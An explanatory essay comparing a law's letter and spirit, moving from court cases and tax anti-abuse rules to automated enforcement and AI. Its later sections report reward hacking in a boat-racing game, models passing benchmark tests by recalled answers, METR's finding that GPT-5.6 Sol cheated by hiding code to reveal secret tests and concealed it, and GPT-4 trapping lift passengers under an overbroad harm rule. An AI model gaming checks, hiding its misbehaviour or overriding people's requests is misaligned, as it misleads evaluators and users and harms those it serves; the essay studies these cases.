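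In *Chapman*, 1,000 doses of LSD weighed 5.7 grams with the paper, but the drug alone weighed about 0.05 grams. One gram triggered a five-year minimum sentence. A dealer would therefore reach the minimum with about 175 doses on paper or 20,000 doses of the pure drug, and with fewer doses on thicker paper. If the aim was to punish large dealers more severely than small ones, counting the paper's weight defeats it. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had chosen to punish by the total quantity sold, whether pure or diluted. But that is also a claim about purpose, and it makes more sense for powders that dealers dilute than for paper.

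Part of the disagreement is about what interpretation is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, scholars have no consensus on whether interpreters seek the linguistic meaning of a text, the best resolution of a dispute, or the text's contribution to the content of the law. Easterbrook's chemistry will seem relevant to someone who wants the linguistic meaning, but probably not to someone who wants the best resolution.

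### A legislature may not share one intention

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle (1992) argued, in an article subtitled *Legislative Intent as Oxymoron*, that Congress is a "they" and not an "it". Majority voting can produce a law without producing any ranking of goals that the group holds. Suppose three park councillors choose among banning all vehicles, banning only motor vehicles, and setting a speed limit with no ban:

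| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Total ban | Motor ban | Speed limit |
| Sam | Motor ban | Speed limit | Total ban |
| Tess | Speed limit | Total ban | Motor ban |

Two of the three prefer the total ban to the motor ban, two prefer the motor ban to the speed limit, and two prefer the speed limit to the total ban. If the council first votes between the motor ban and the speed limit, and then sets the winner against the total ban, the total ban passes. If it votes between the two bans first, the speed limit passes. The council therefore never had a preference for quiet over access that a judge could later measure.

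Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* describes simpler problems. Legislators may not think about a detail, they may hide what they want, or different members of a coalition may have inconsistent intentions. A textualist can still read the text they passed, but the essay notes that these problems undermine the claim that textualism discovers determinate meanings in legal texts.

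The best reply to Shepsle's argument comes from Hart and Sacks, who asked judges to attribute a sensible purpose to the statute rather than tally what legislators were thinking. People attribute purposes to committees and companies every day. Legislators who vote for a bill after reading a committee's explanation may also be accepting that explanation, at least roughly. Shepsle's argument is strong against a judge who claims to know how a divided legislature would have settled a contested detail. It has little force in *Riggs*, because there is no sign that any legislator wanted murderers to inherit.

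### Laws that pursue an aim only so far

Even when everyone agrees on a law's purpose, that purpose doesn't determine how far the law should go. Suppose a city requires sprinklers in hotels with 20 or more rooms. The purpose is to save guests from fires, and a fire is just as dangerous in a hotel with 19 rooms. A judge who extended the rule to that hotel would serve the purpose but might undo a deal, because some councillors may have voted for sprinklers only because small hotels were exempt.

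Easterbrook made this argument in *Statutes' Domains* (1983), and John Manning, another leading textualist, developed it in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006) and other articles. Manning argues that legislators may have accepted odd wording to get a bill passed. The bargaining is often private, so a judge can't reliably distinguish a compromise from an oversight. In *Holy Trinity*, for example, the exemption for singers but not ministers may have been an accident or all that the supporters of exemptions could get.

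Purposivists can reply that the exemption has a purpose too, and that a judge should respect it. They can add that many strange results come from cases that nobody foresaw and therefore nobody bargained over. The compromise argument is strongest when a text draws a line on a disputed subject, such as the cost of sprinklers. It is weaker when someone arranges his affairs to get a benefit meant for others. A hotel with 20 rooms that nails one door shut was probably not the kind of small hotel the councillors had in mind. Textualists would still be inclined to let it keep the exemption and leave the council to amend the rule.

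### How broadly to state the purpose

People can also agree on a law's general aim but describe it more or less broadly, and so reach different results. Fuller said that everyone can see the target of the statute on sleeping in stations, and he described a drunken tramp spread out on a bench while weary passengers stand. But this picture fits several purposes, which diverge when someone applies them to other people:

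| Purpose | Passenger asleep upright | Man settling down with a blanket | Stranded family asleep across four seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep seats free for passengers | Allowed | Fined | Doubtful |
| Keep stations from becoming lodgings | Allowed | Fined | Probably allowed |
| Keep stations quiet and pleasant | Fined if he snores loudly | Probably fined | Doubtful |

The broadest of these purposes could also justify fining a busker, even though a busker isn't sleeping. The narrowest, "to stop people sleeping in stations", merely repeats the text and can't help to interpret it.

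One reply is that judges have better evidence than a mental picture. In *Heydon's Case* (1584), English judges said that an interpreter should ask what the law was before the statute, what problem that law failed to solve, what remedy Parliament chose, and why. If the railway had just received hundreds of complaints about a lack of seats, the first purpose would be the most likely. People may also have fairly stable habits of attributing purposes. *Purposes in Law and in Life* (de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies that connect how people attribute purposes to rules with how they attribute purposes outside the law, which is some evidence that the process isn't arbitrary. However, people who use the same criteria can still reach different answers, because they may weigh the criteria differently or know different facts.

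### Whether the person bound had warning

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "motor vehicle". William McBoyle had taken a stolen plane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a federal law made it a crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. The law's definition of the term included any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Its likely purpose was to catch thieves who moved stolen property beyond the reach of the local police, which is even easier with a plane than with a car. The Court nevertheless reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes doubted that a thief would consult the text before stealing, but thought the law should still give fair warning in language that "the common world will understand".

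Purposivists can answer that many people never read the text and may have a better idea of a law's general purpose. Elmer Palmer, for example, could hardly claim to be surprised at losing his inheritance. The textualists' assumption that ordinary meaning gives ordinary people fair notice is also doubtful. According to *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, experiments show that lay readers take legal texts to communicate technical legal meanings as well as ordinary ones.

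The objection about warning applies mainly when a judge uses the spirit of a rule to penalize someone its words don't cover. It is a good reason not to fine the man with the blanket. It doesn't justify fining the sleeping passenger, because nobody needs warning that a judge will spare him a penalty. The objection also applies to people who lose a benefit or right they relied on, such as a taxpayer who planned a sale around the exact words of an exemption.

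### Who may declare the purpose

Irish law used to require a year's "continuous residence" from people applying for citizenship. Roderick Jones, an Australian, had spent about 100 days of that year abroad. In 2019 a High Court judge held that "continuous" meant unbroken, so even a single day abroad would disqualify an applicant. A few months later the Court of Appeal rejected this in favour of a more purposive and pragmatic reading. It accepted the justice minister's practice of allowing absences of up to six weeks, but Jones, who had been away for longer, still lost.

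Few people would defend the single-day rule. But the purpose of the residence requirement can't explain why the limit should be six weeks and not eight. An official chose the number, and the judges found it reasonable. In 2023 the legislature replaced the six-week limit with a basic allowance of 70 days.

Whoever has the power to put a rule's spirit above its words may also use it to help the side he likes. Katz tested this in experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Participants who were told to focus on the plain meaning were less swayed by sympathy than those told to consider the legislature's intention or policy. This supports the textualists' claim that words restrain judges. It doesn't show that the plain-meaning decisions were better, since a judge who felt no sympathy for the LSD dealer would still count the weight of the paper.

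The main reply is that someone must also have the authority to declare what the words mean. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1964 ban on job discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender workers. The majority and the three dissenters both claimed to be following the text. Sticking to the words reduces a judge's freedom in cases like the rector's, where the words are clear, but it may not do so by much where good readers disagree about what the words mean.

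### How ordinary people judge letter and spirit

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked American adults whether someone should get a ticket. Some participants considered a driver going 57 mph or 87 mph where the limit was 55. Others saw a car parked over a painted line, either towards a wall or into the next space. In a third study, the driver was either a disabled person using a disabled space without the required licence plate, or someone who had the plate but no disability. These are the shares who wanted a ticket:

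| Study | People | Broke only the letter | Broke both | Broke only the spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 81 | 0% | 87.8% | Not tested |
| Parking over a line | 61 | 51.6% | 96.6% | Not tested |
| Disabled space | 60 | 56.7% | Not tested | 33.3% |

The first two studies show that people punish a breach much more readily when it also defeats the rule's purpose. Speeding is a weak test because people may simply forgive a driver who is only 2 mph over the limit. The parking study avoids this problem, since both cars were over the line. In two further studies, with 122 and 40 usable participants, people who thought someone had violated a law's intention were more likely to blame that person.

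The researchers concluded that the spirit accounts for blame "above and beyond" the letter, but the disabled-space study supports a more modest conclusion. In that study, 33.3% of participants would ticket a driver who had complied with the text, so the spirit can produce blame by itself. But 56.7% would ticket the disabled driver who broke only the letter, even though just 36.7% thought she had violated the law's intention. With 60 participants, the difference in ticketing rates could be due to chance.

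Later experiments asked people only whether someone had broken the rule. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested several kinds of case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) illustrates with a park rule meant to keep visitors safe. A car driven at full speed violates both the rule's text and its purpose. Fuller's truck violates only the text, and a person on foot who swings a chainsaw in all directions violates only the purpose. Participants most often said the rule was broken when both were violated, less often when only the text was, and least often when only the purpose was. The encyclopedia also reports that morally good purposes affect such judgments much more than bad ones do, so people may be enforcing their own values as well as the lawmaker's.

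*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports research with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. According to Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), one scenario concerned a law that punished drivers if a breathalyser found any trace of alcohol. A driver who has just used an alcoholic mouthwash violates the law's text but not its purpose of avoiding accidents, while a driver who has taken ecstasy does the reverse. People tended to rely more on the text than on the purpose, though how much more varied considerably by country. Legal experts relied on the text more than laypeople did because they were more inclined to set aside their own view of whether the conduct was wrong.

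The team also tested whether the need to coordinate might help explain textualism. When two players who could not communicate had an incentive to give the same answer, they moved further towards the literal meaning. This might be sensible. Suppose 95% of people think the mouthwash driver broke the text of the rule, but only 60% think punishing him would serve its purpose. Two players who both follow the text will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but if both follow their view of the purpose, they will agree only 52% of the time. Judges who want similar cases to come out alike have much the same incentive, especially if their moral views differ.

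However, people can also coordinate on a rule's purpose. Salima Issina-Shorman and colleagues, in an abstract in the University of Tartu's *Law's Many Users* (2025), describe two follow-up experiments. In the first, with 176 people, participants who had coordinated with a literal-minded partner were more likely to find that the mouthwash driver broke the rule, and that the ecstasy driver did not, than participants whose partner had followed the purpose. In the second, with 175 people, participants carried the habit of reading literally over to a new rule, but not the habit of following the purpose. A plausible explanation is that agreeing on the purpose of one rule gives people little idea of what a partner will see as the purpose of another. If courts work the same way, purposive judges could be consistent about a law they have interpreted before but would have trouble doing the same with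 a new one.

In these studies, the rule's purpose was generally clear or easy to guess, so participants seldom faced the hardest problems with appeals to the spirit, such as having to identify a single aim for a divided legislature, decide how broadly to state it, or notice that it was part of a compromise. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people weigh a known purpose than of whether they can work one out themselves.

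### The spirit written into tax law

Lawmakers can instruct readers to consider purpose. *The defocalizing effect of international courts* quotes an example, Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning in context and "in the light of its object and purpose". Here purpose helps interpreters understand the words. General anti-abuse rules in tax law, the usual legislative answer to creative compliance, go further by letting officials cancel an advantage that a taxpayer obtained by complying with the words.

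Britain's rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies only if it would be reasonable to conclude that getting a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement. Ordinary tax planning often meets that condition, so the arrangement must also be abusive, which means that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The circumstances to consider include whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

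The rule deliberately repeats "reasonable" so that a judge asks whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement reasonable, rather than whether she does. Suppose an investor sells a painting around a circle of six companies in one day, ends up owning it again, and claims a loss of 1,000,000. Relief for losses exists for people who have lost money, and he hasn't. Hardly anyone could defend the scheme, so it is abusive. If tax experts are honestly divided about an arrangement, the rule doesn't apply to it. The rule therefore avoids many disputes about where the spirit of a law ends by covering only cases well beyond that point, but it also lets some fairly artificial schemes through.

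Parliament also addressed who declares the purpose. The tax authority must prove abuse, and must first refer the case to an independent advisory panel. The panel's opinion doesn't bind courts or tribunals, but they must take it into account, along with official guidance the panel has approved. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel decided that a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion was not a reasonable course of action. Such opinions give advisers some warning, but they can't supply a principle for a tax provision that never had one. Manning's point about compromises applies to many tax reliefs, because an exemption may exist only because an industry lobbied for it.

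The American test grew out of court decisions, including *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned, without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it six days after its creation, following the statutory steps for a corporate reorganisation. The Supreme Court held that this was not the kind of reorganisation Congress meant. Later courts turned such reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress defined in the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it.

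This test replaces a question about what Congress wanted with questions about money and motives, which are easier to investigate, but its boundary is still unclear. A taxpayer who relies on expected profit has to show that it is "substantial" in relation to the tax saving, and Congress set no percentage. Suppose a transaction has an expected profit before tax of 20,000 and would save 400,000 in tax, both in present value. The profit is 5% of the saving, which probably isn't enough. If the taxpayer loses, he owes the 400,000 and a penalty of 20%, or 40% if he did not adequately disclose the transaction, and his good faith is no defence. In Britain the penalty can be 60% of the tax advantage. Large penalties for crossing an unclear line may make people avoid some lawful transactions, just as the factory owner took more care than the law required.

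The greater uncertainty is about when the American doctrine is "relevant". Congress left that to the earlier case law, and it wanted people to enter into some transactions that fail both parts of the test. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court allowed tax credits for solar water heaters that would have lost money without the credits, because Congress had created them to make such investments worthwhile. But in 2023, in a case brought by the telecommunications company Liberty Global, a federal court in Colorado held that relevance is not a separate question and that the two-part test itself determines when the doctrine applies. On that view, the solar investors would probably lose their credits unless a judge again asked what the credits were for.

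## Exact rules carried out by machines

A judge applying the American economic substance test can decide what counts as a "substantial" profit when a case arrives. A program can't apply the test until a programmer has replaced "substantial" with a number, such as 10% of the tax saving. The programmer also has to choose an interest rate for calculating present values and decide how to treat a taxpayer at exactly 10%. Congress never made these choices, so someone has to make them before the program handles its first case.

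Lawmakers in Mesopotamia were arranging laws as explicit if-then rules by about 2100 BC, according to *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (2025). The people who applied those rules could hear what had happened before deciding whether a condition was met. But designers of automated systems have to make all such decisions beforehand, as Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*.

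One example is the red-light camera, which photographs a car that enters a junction after the light has changed, often with a grace period of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. A computer then uses the number plate to find the owner's address, and prints and posts the ticket. An officer at the junction might let off a driver who had moved forward to make way for an ambulance. The camera system makes that exception only if its designers provided for it.

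### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Two years earlier, the same four researchers, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, had tested how much interpretation a speed limit requires. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers separately wrote programs to find speeding violations and issue mock tickets, using data from a sensor that recorded one car's speed during an hour-long commute.

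The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks. One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third group got a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and the researchers explained it to them.

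Every program used the same speeds and limits, but the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students in the letter-of-the-law group in particular found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would have.

Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second for an hour, on a road with a 55 mph limit throughout. Of the 3,600 readings, 600 are above 55, and they fall into 12 separate stretches. In one of these stretches the car briefly goes above 60, but it never reaches 65.

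| What the program counts (invented figures) | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 600 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55 | 12 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 60 | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 65 | 0 |

These programs all do the arithmetic correctly, but they differ in what they count as one offence and how much excess speed they allow. An officer with a speed gun usually measures a car once, so legislators had little reason to specify when one act of speeding ends and the next begins. This gap in the law started to matter only when a machine could measure speed continuously.

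Tolerance also has a practical justification. The researchers found that hills pushed the car above the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to that speed. A program without tolerance would punish drivers for something they can't fully control.

The students had no legal training and nobody had to pay the tickets, so the range probably exaggerates how much professional teams would differ. The researchers suggested that legislatures or police forces could reduce the variation with a software specification and rigorous testing. This should work, but only because whoever writes the specification has already chosen a row of the table. If that person is a contractor or a junior official, the choice between 1 ticket and 600 may get much less scrutiny than the legislature gave the choice between 55 and 60 mph.

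*Cod(e)ifying The Law*, a later study of how programmers translate legal text into code, starts from a similar view of the task. According to its abstract, programmers must draw on relevant expertise, interpret the text, and negotiate the dynamics and interests of their team. Two competent teams could therefore produce different programs from the same statute without either misreading it.

Lawmakers can try to avoid this by writing with the machine in mind, but they don't always succeed. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a regulation on road transport and the tachograph, the device that records a lorry's movements. It argues that laws meant for automatic enforcement should be logically perfect and unambiguous but sometimes are not. Measuring time is one source of ambiguity. Suppose a rule allows at most 270 minutes of driving without a break, which could mean either the number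 of minutes that include any movement or the total time spent moving. If a lorry in a traffic jam moves for five seconds in every minute, a program using the first reading records 60 minutes of driving after an hour, while one using the second records five.

### Leniency that nobody wrote down

Hartzog and his colleagues argue that legislatures wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that officials would enforce them only sometimes. If the fine for speeding is 100 and the police catch one speeding trip in 200, the expected fine per speeding trip is 0.50. If sensors catch every speeding trip, the expected fine rises 200-fold to 100 without any change to the text of the law. The legislators who set the fine may never have wanted that increase.

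They could respond by cutting the fine or writing a tolerance into the program. But once drivers learn that tickets start at 61 mph, the limit is effectively 60. Hartzog and his colleagues would rather keep some human judgement in the process. A city could automate the detection of offences, for instance, but let people decide which ones deserve a penalty.

This gives up some of the main benefit of automation. The researchers acknowledge that a machine can reduce biased enforcement by treating the same input the same way every time. Jacksonville's vagrancy ordinance let the police single out unpopular people. A camera can't do that, but an official who decides which of its photographs become tickets can.

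### Publishing law as a program

A government could instead publish a program alongside its statute, so that everyone could see the programmers' choices. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. Its designers treat the tax code as if it were already a program for lawyers and accountants to carry out. The M++ program follows the tax code clause by clause, so a tax lawyer can check each part of the program against the matching part of the law. The language is also suited to mathematical proofs that a program is correct.

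Unlike the IRS's online tool, a program that follows the statute directly doesn't inherit the omissions in an agency's summaries. But a proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification interprets the law properly. If two lawyers read a clause differently, a program can be proved correct for each reading.

Someone must also decide what happens when the program and the statute disagree. If the statute prevails, the program is only official guidance, and a taxpayer who relies on it may end up like the home seller who followed the mistaken IRS publication. If the program prevails, a programming error becomes law until somebody amends it. Tax is probably one of the easier subjects for this approach because so much of it is already arithmetic. A program for the Belgian duty to "properly perform" a director's tasks would need much content that the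 legislature never supplied.

### Points for going in circles

Programmers also write exact rules for machines to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a reward function assigns each result a number. Training changes the system so that it collects more reward. A reward function has no borderline cases for the computer that calculates it. In Diver's terms, the function is perfectly transparent but can still have poor congruence with the designer's aim.

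*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a well-known case in which OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it scored. The designers did not anticipate that it could score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. Points were a stand-in for racing well, as 90% of an asset's value was for buying it. The accountants with their 89% leases knew what their rule was for, but nothing suggests that the boat system did, and a system with no concept of a race would have produced the same result.

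### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite is another exact rule of this kind. Programmers write a set of automatic checks and treat code as correct if it passes them all. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, uses such tests to measure how well AI models fix software. Each problem comes from a fault that people had reported and fixed in a real project. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests its own fix must pass.

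OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases, which is 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
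| Tests check for something the description did not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, a tool for drawing diagrams of programs ignored some information about data types, and the model had to make the tool use it. The original programmer had added a function called "get_annotation". The tests require a function with that name, but the description doesn't give the name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another problem, the original fix dealt with three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

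Dan-Cohen's distinction between rules for the public and rules for officials fits these problems well. The description guides the model, and the tests serve as the rule for officials. Unlike in his duress example, the hidden rule here is the stricter one, so a model can meet every requirement in the description and still fail the tests.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tests will be more common among these than in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed share of the benchmark would be 16.4%, and an engineer who fixed every fault correctly but failed all 82 flawed tests would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress may have come from the tests. OpenAI has an interest in blaming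 a benchmark that its own models fail, but it published examples that outsiders can check.

Models also passed tests that they should have failed. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One set of tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the same software. The projects are public, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. The flawed tests therefore favored models that had been trained on the answers over models that only wrote good code.

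OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder, it then audited SWE-bench Pro too, found roughly 30% of the tasks flawed, and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the public problems are flawed, the best model, which scored 80.3%, passed at least a third of the flawed ones. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

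### One model, three scores

An evaluator who notices that a model has got round a test has to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it was trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

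METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallowed, instead of solving the task as intended. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

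| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because a horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 20 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Twenty hours is therefore beyond the model's horizon by the first method but within it by the other two. Dropping the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval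 for the middle estimate is so wide.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible default, because a user who wants working software gains nothing from an answer obtained by cheating. But it probably understates what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures something closer to skill at passing tests.

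All three scores depend on people's judgment of what the tasks were for. The automatic scorer had accepted the stolen answers, and METR could call them cheating only by considering the task's purpose. The model broke a rule when it used a strategy that the instructions had forbidden, and it used a loophole when it exploited a bug that they didn't mention. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the 11.3-hour figure may partly reflect how clear the instructions were.

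### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should expect reward functions to go wrong in this way, and they compare reward functions to contracts. The ideal contract would specify what an agent earns for every action in every possible situation, but economists agree that nobody can normally write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) takes up the comparison and adds that attempts at complete contracts end up "complex and strange". The same description would fit parts of the Prussian code.

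Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in reward design:

| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | The designer can't either |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | So does more engineering |
| A court couldn't verify the facts | Nobody knows how to make a system learn that reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |

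The comparison is strongest for unforeseen cases. The boat designers could not list every way of scoring points, for the same reason that Hart's lawmaker could not list every object that might enter a park. The comparison is also useful for designing rewards. Economists have shown that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, if the designer of a self-driving car also wants it to cooperate with other drivers, which is harder to measure than speed, she may need to reward speed less.

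Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that when a machine's written reward differs from what its designer wanted, the machine may act against the designer's interests much as a self-interested employee would, because its training follows the reward as written. They are answering an objection they raise themselves. A human agent has her own interests, which a contract has to align with her employer's, but a machine gets its goal from its designer, so the two should have nothing to bargain over.

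### The missing court

The comparison fails on the question of who fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from an earlier paper on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase of water in its path. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each box and loses 1 for the time a detour takes. Going round the vase would earn it 9 points instead of 10, so a robot that maximises its reward goes straight ahead and breaks the vase.

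A person hired on the same terms would walk round the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and other people would think badly of her. She would probably also feel ashamed. Her contract also has what lawyers call implied terms, which courts supply from law, custom and shared ideas of reasonable conduct. She and her employer can usually predict these terms without going to court, so they can sign a short contract.

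A reward function has no implied terms. If it awards 10 for a trip, the agent receives 10 even if the designer would not have wanted to reward that trip. The designer can add a penalty of 200 for breaking a vase, but the next obstacle may be a laptop cable, which the penalty doesn't cover. The designer can also rewrite the reward after seeing the damage, as a legislature amends a statute, but that only affects later training, whereas a court can correct the result in the case that exposed the gap.

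Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers need to build machines that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They consider programming in a fixed list of values as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, the right way to treat the vase changes if the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, and changes again if those people regard the vase as sacred.

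The proposal requires a machine to know what people would object to and to let that knowledge affect what it does. A machine could have the first ability without the second. The robot in the example lacks the knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more troubling case, because METR reports that it cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. The concealment suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the model could predict the objection. If so, a better understanding of human norms would not have been enough to prevent the misbehaviour.

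Designers can also have people judge the work. In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. Such reviewers can accept a fix with an unexpected name and reject one that merely satisfies the checks. This turns the exact rule back into a standard, so reviewers may disagree, and OpenAI describes the method as resource-intensive. At $20 per answer, a million practice attempts would cost $20 million to grade, whereas automatic tests can score them for very little. Developers who want a machine to learn from that many attempts will be tempted to keep the exact rule for most of them, even if they also give the machine instructions in ordinary language.

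## Written principles for language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write documents in ordinary language that state how their models should behave. Such a document is called a model specification or, by some developers, a constitution. Many of its principles are standards, such as a duty to respect people's privacy. No simple automatic test can check whether an answer complies with these standards, so developers often use another language model to judge.

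He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how principles enter training in Constitutional AI, a method that the developer Anthropic introduced in 2022. It has two phases:

- Revision: a model answers a range of requests, including harmful ones. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers.
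- Comparison: the new model writes pairs of answers. A judge model picks the answer in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle, and further training rewards answers like the winners.

Suppose a user asks how to find a former colleague's home address, and a judge model compares two answers under a principle about privacy. One answer explains how to search public records, and the other suggests asking a mutual friend to pass on a message. If the judge interprets "privacy" as covering only secret information, it has no reason to mark down the first answer. If it interprets the word as covering anything people would rather keep from strangers, it will pick the second. After training on thousands of such comparisons, how readily the model helps people find addresses will depend on the judge's interpretation, even though the written principle is the same.

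A language model that reads a rule broadly can behave strangely. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They told it that it was operating a lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 closed the doors and kept the lift where it was. After 16 simulated hours, with one passenger crying, it still had not let them out.

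### Five judges and 56 principles

To measure how much model judges disagree, He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. They asked five open-weight models whether the chatbot's responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two principles, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required responses to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other rights, and the other required them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

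The researchers measured the size of these disagreements by their entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say yes, the entropy in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This score is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly divided. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97, so a single dissenter among five judges produces most of the maximum score.

Judges may disagree less often in real training than in the experiment, because the researchers changed the form of the principles. With Anthropic's versions, the judge chooses which of two responses does more to support some value. The adapted versions are commands that a response either obeys or breaks. If the response is a pasta recipe, the judge has to decide whether a text that never mentions equality "clearly recognizes" a right to it. A literal reader will probably say no, and a charitable one will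 say yes because nothing in the recipe denies the right. Many of the disagreements probably come from conversations like this, where the principle is irrelevant. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI also applies principles without checking whether they are relevant, so the problem exists in real training too, but the figures for 20 principles don't show how large it is.

### Telling the judges how to read

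One remedy is to prescribe a method of interpretation. He and colleagues chose the five principles that divided the judges most and collected judgments on 5,000 conversations, first without a method and then with each of 12 methods adapted from law. Two of the methods were a narrow reading, close to textualism, and a broad reading, close to purposivism. The other ten came from canons, traditional rules of thumb that lawyers use to read statutes.

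For all five principles, average disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no method, but the benefit of having one varied a lot. The researchers compared the average fall in disagreement where the judges had been divided with the average rise where they had been unanimous. By this measure, most methods helped with a principle about minimising assumptions about the user, but only one of the 12 helped with the principle about humanity's benefit. The second result understates the benefit, because the judges had been unanimous about that principle in fewer than 15% of conversations, and the measure gives those conversations as much weight as all the others combined.

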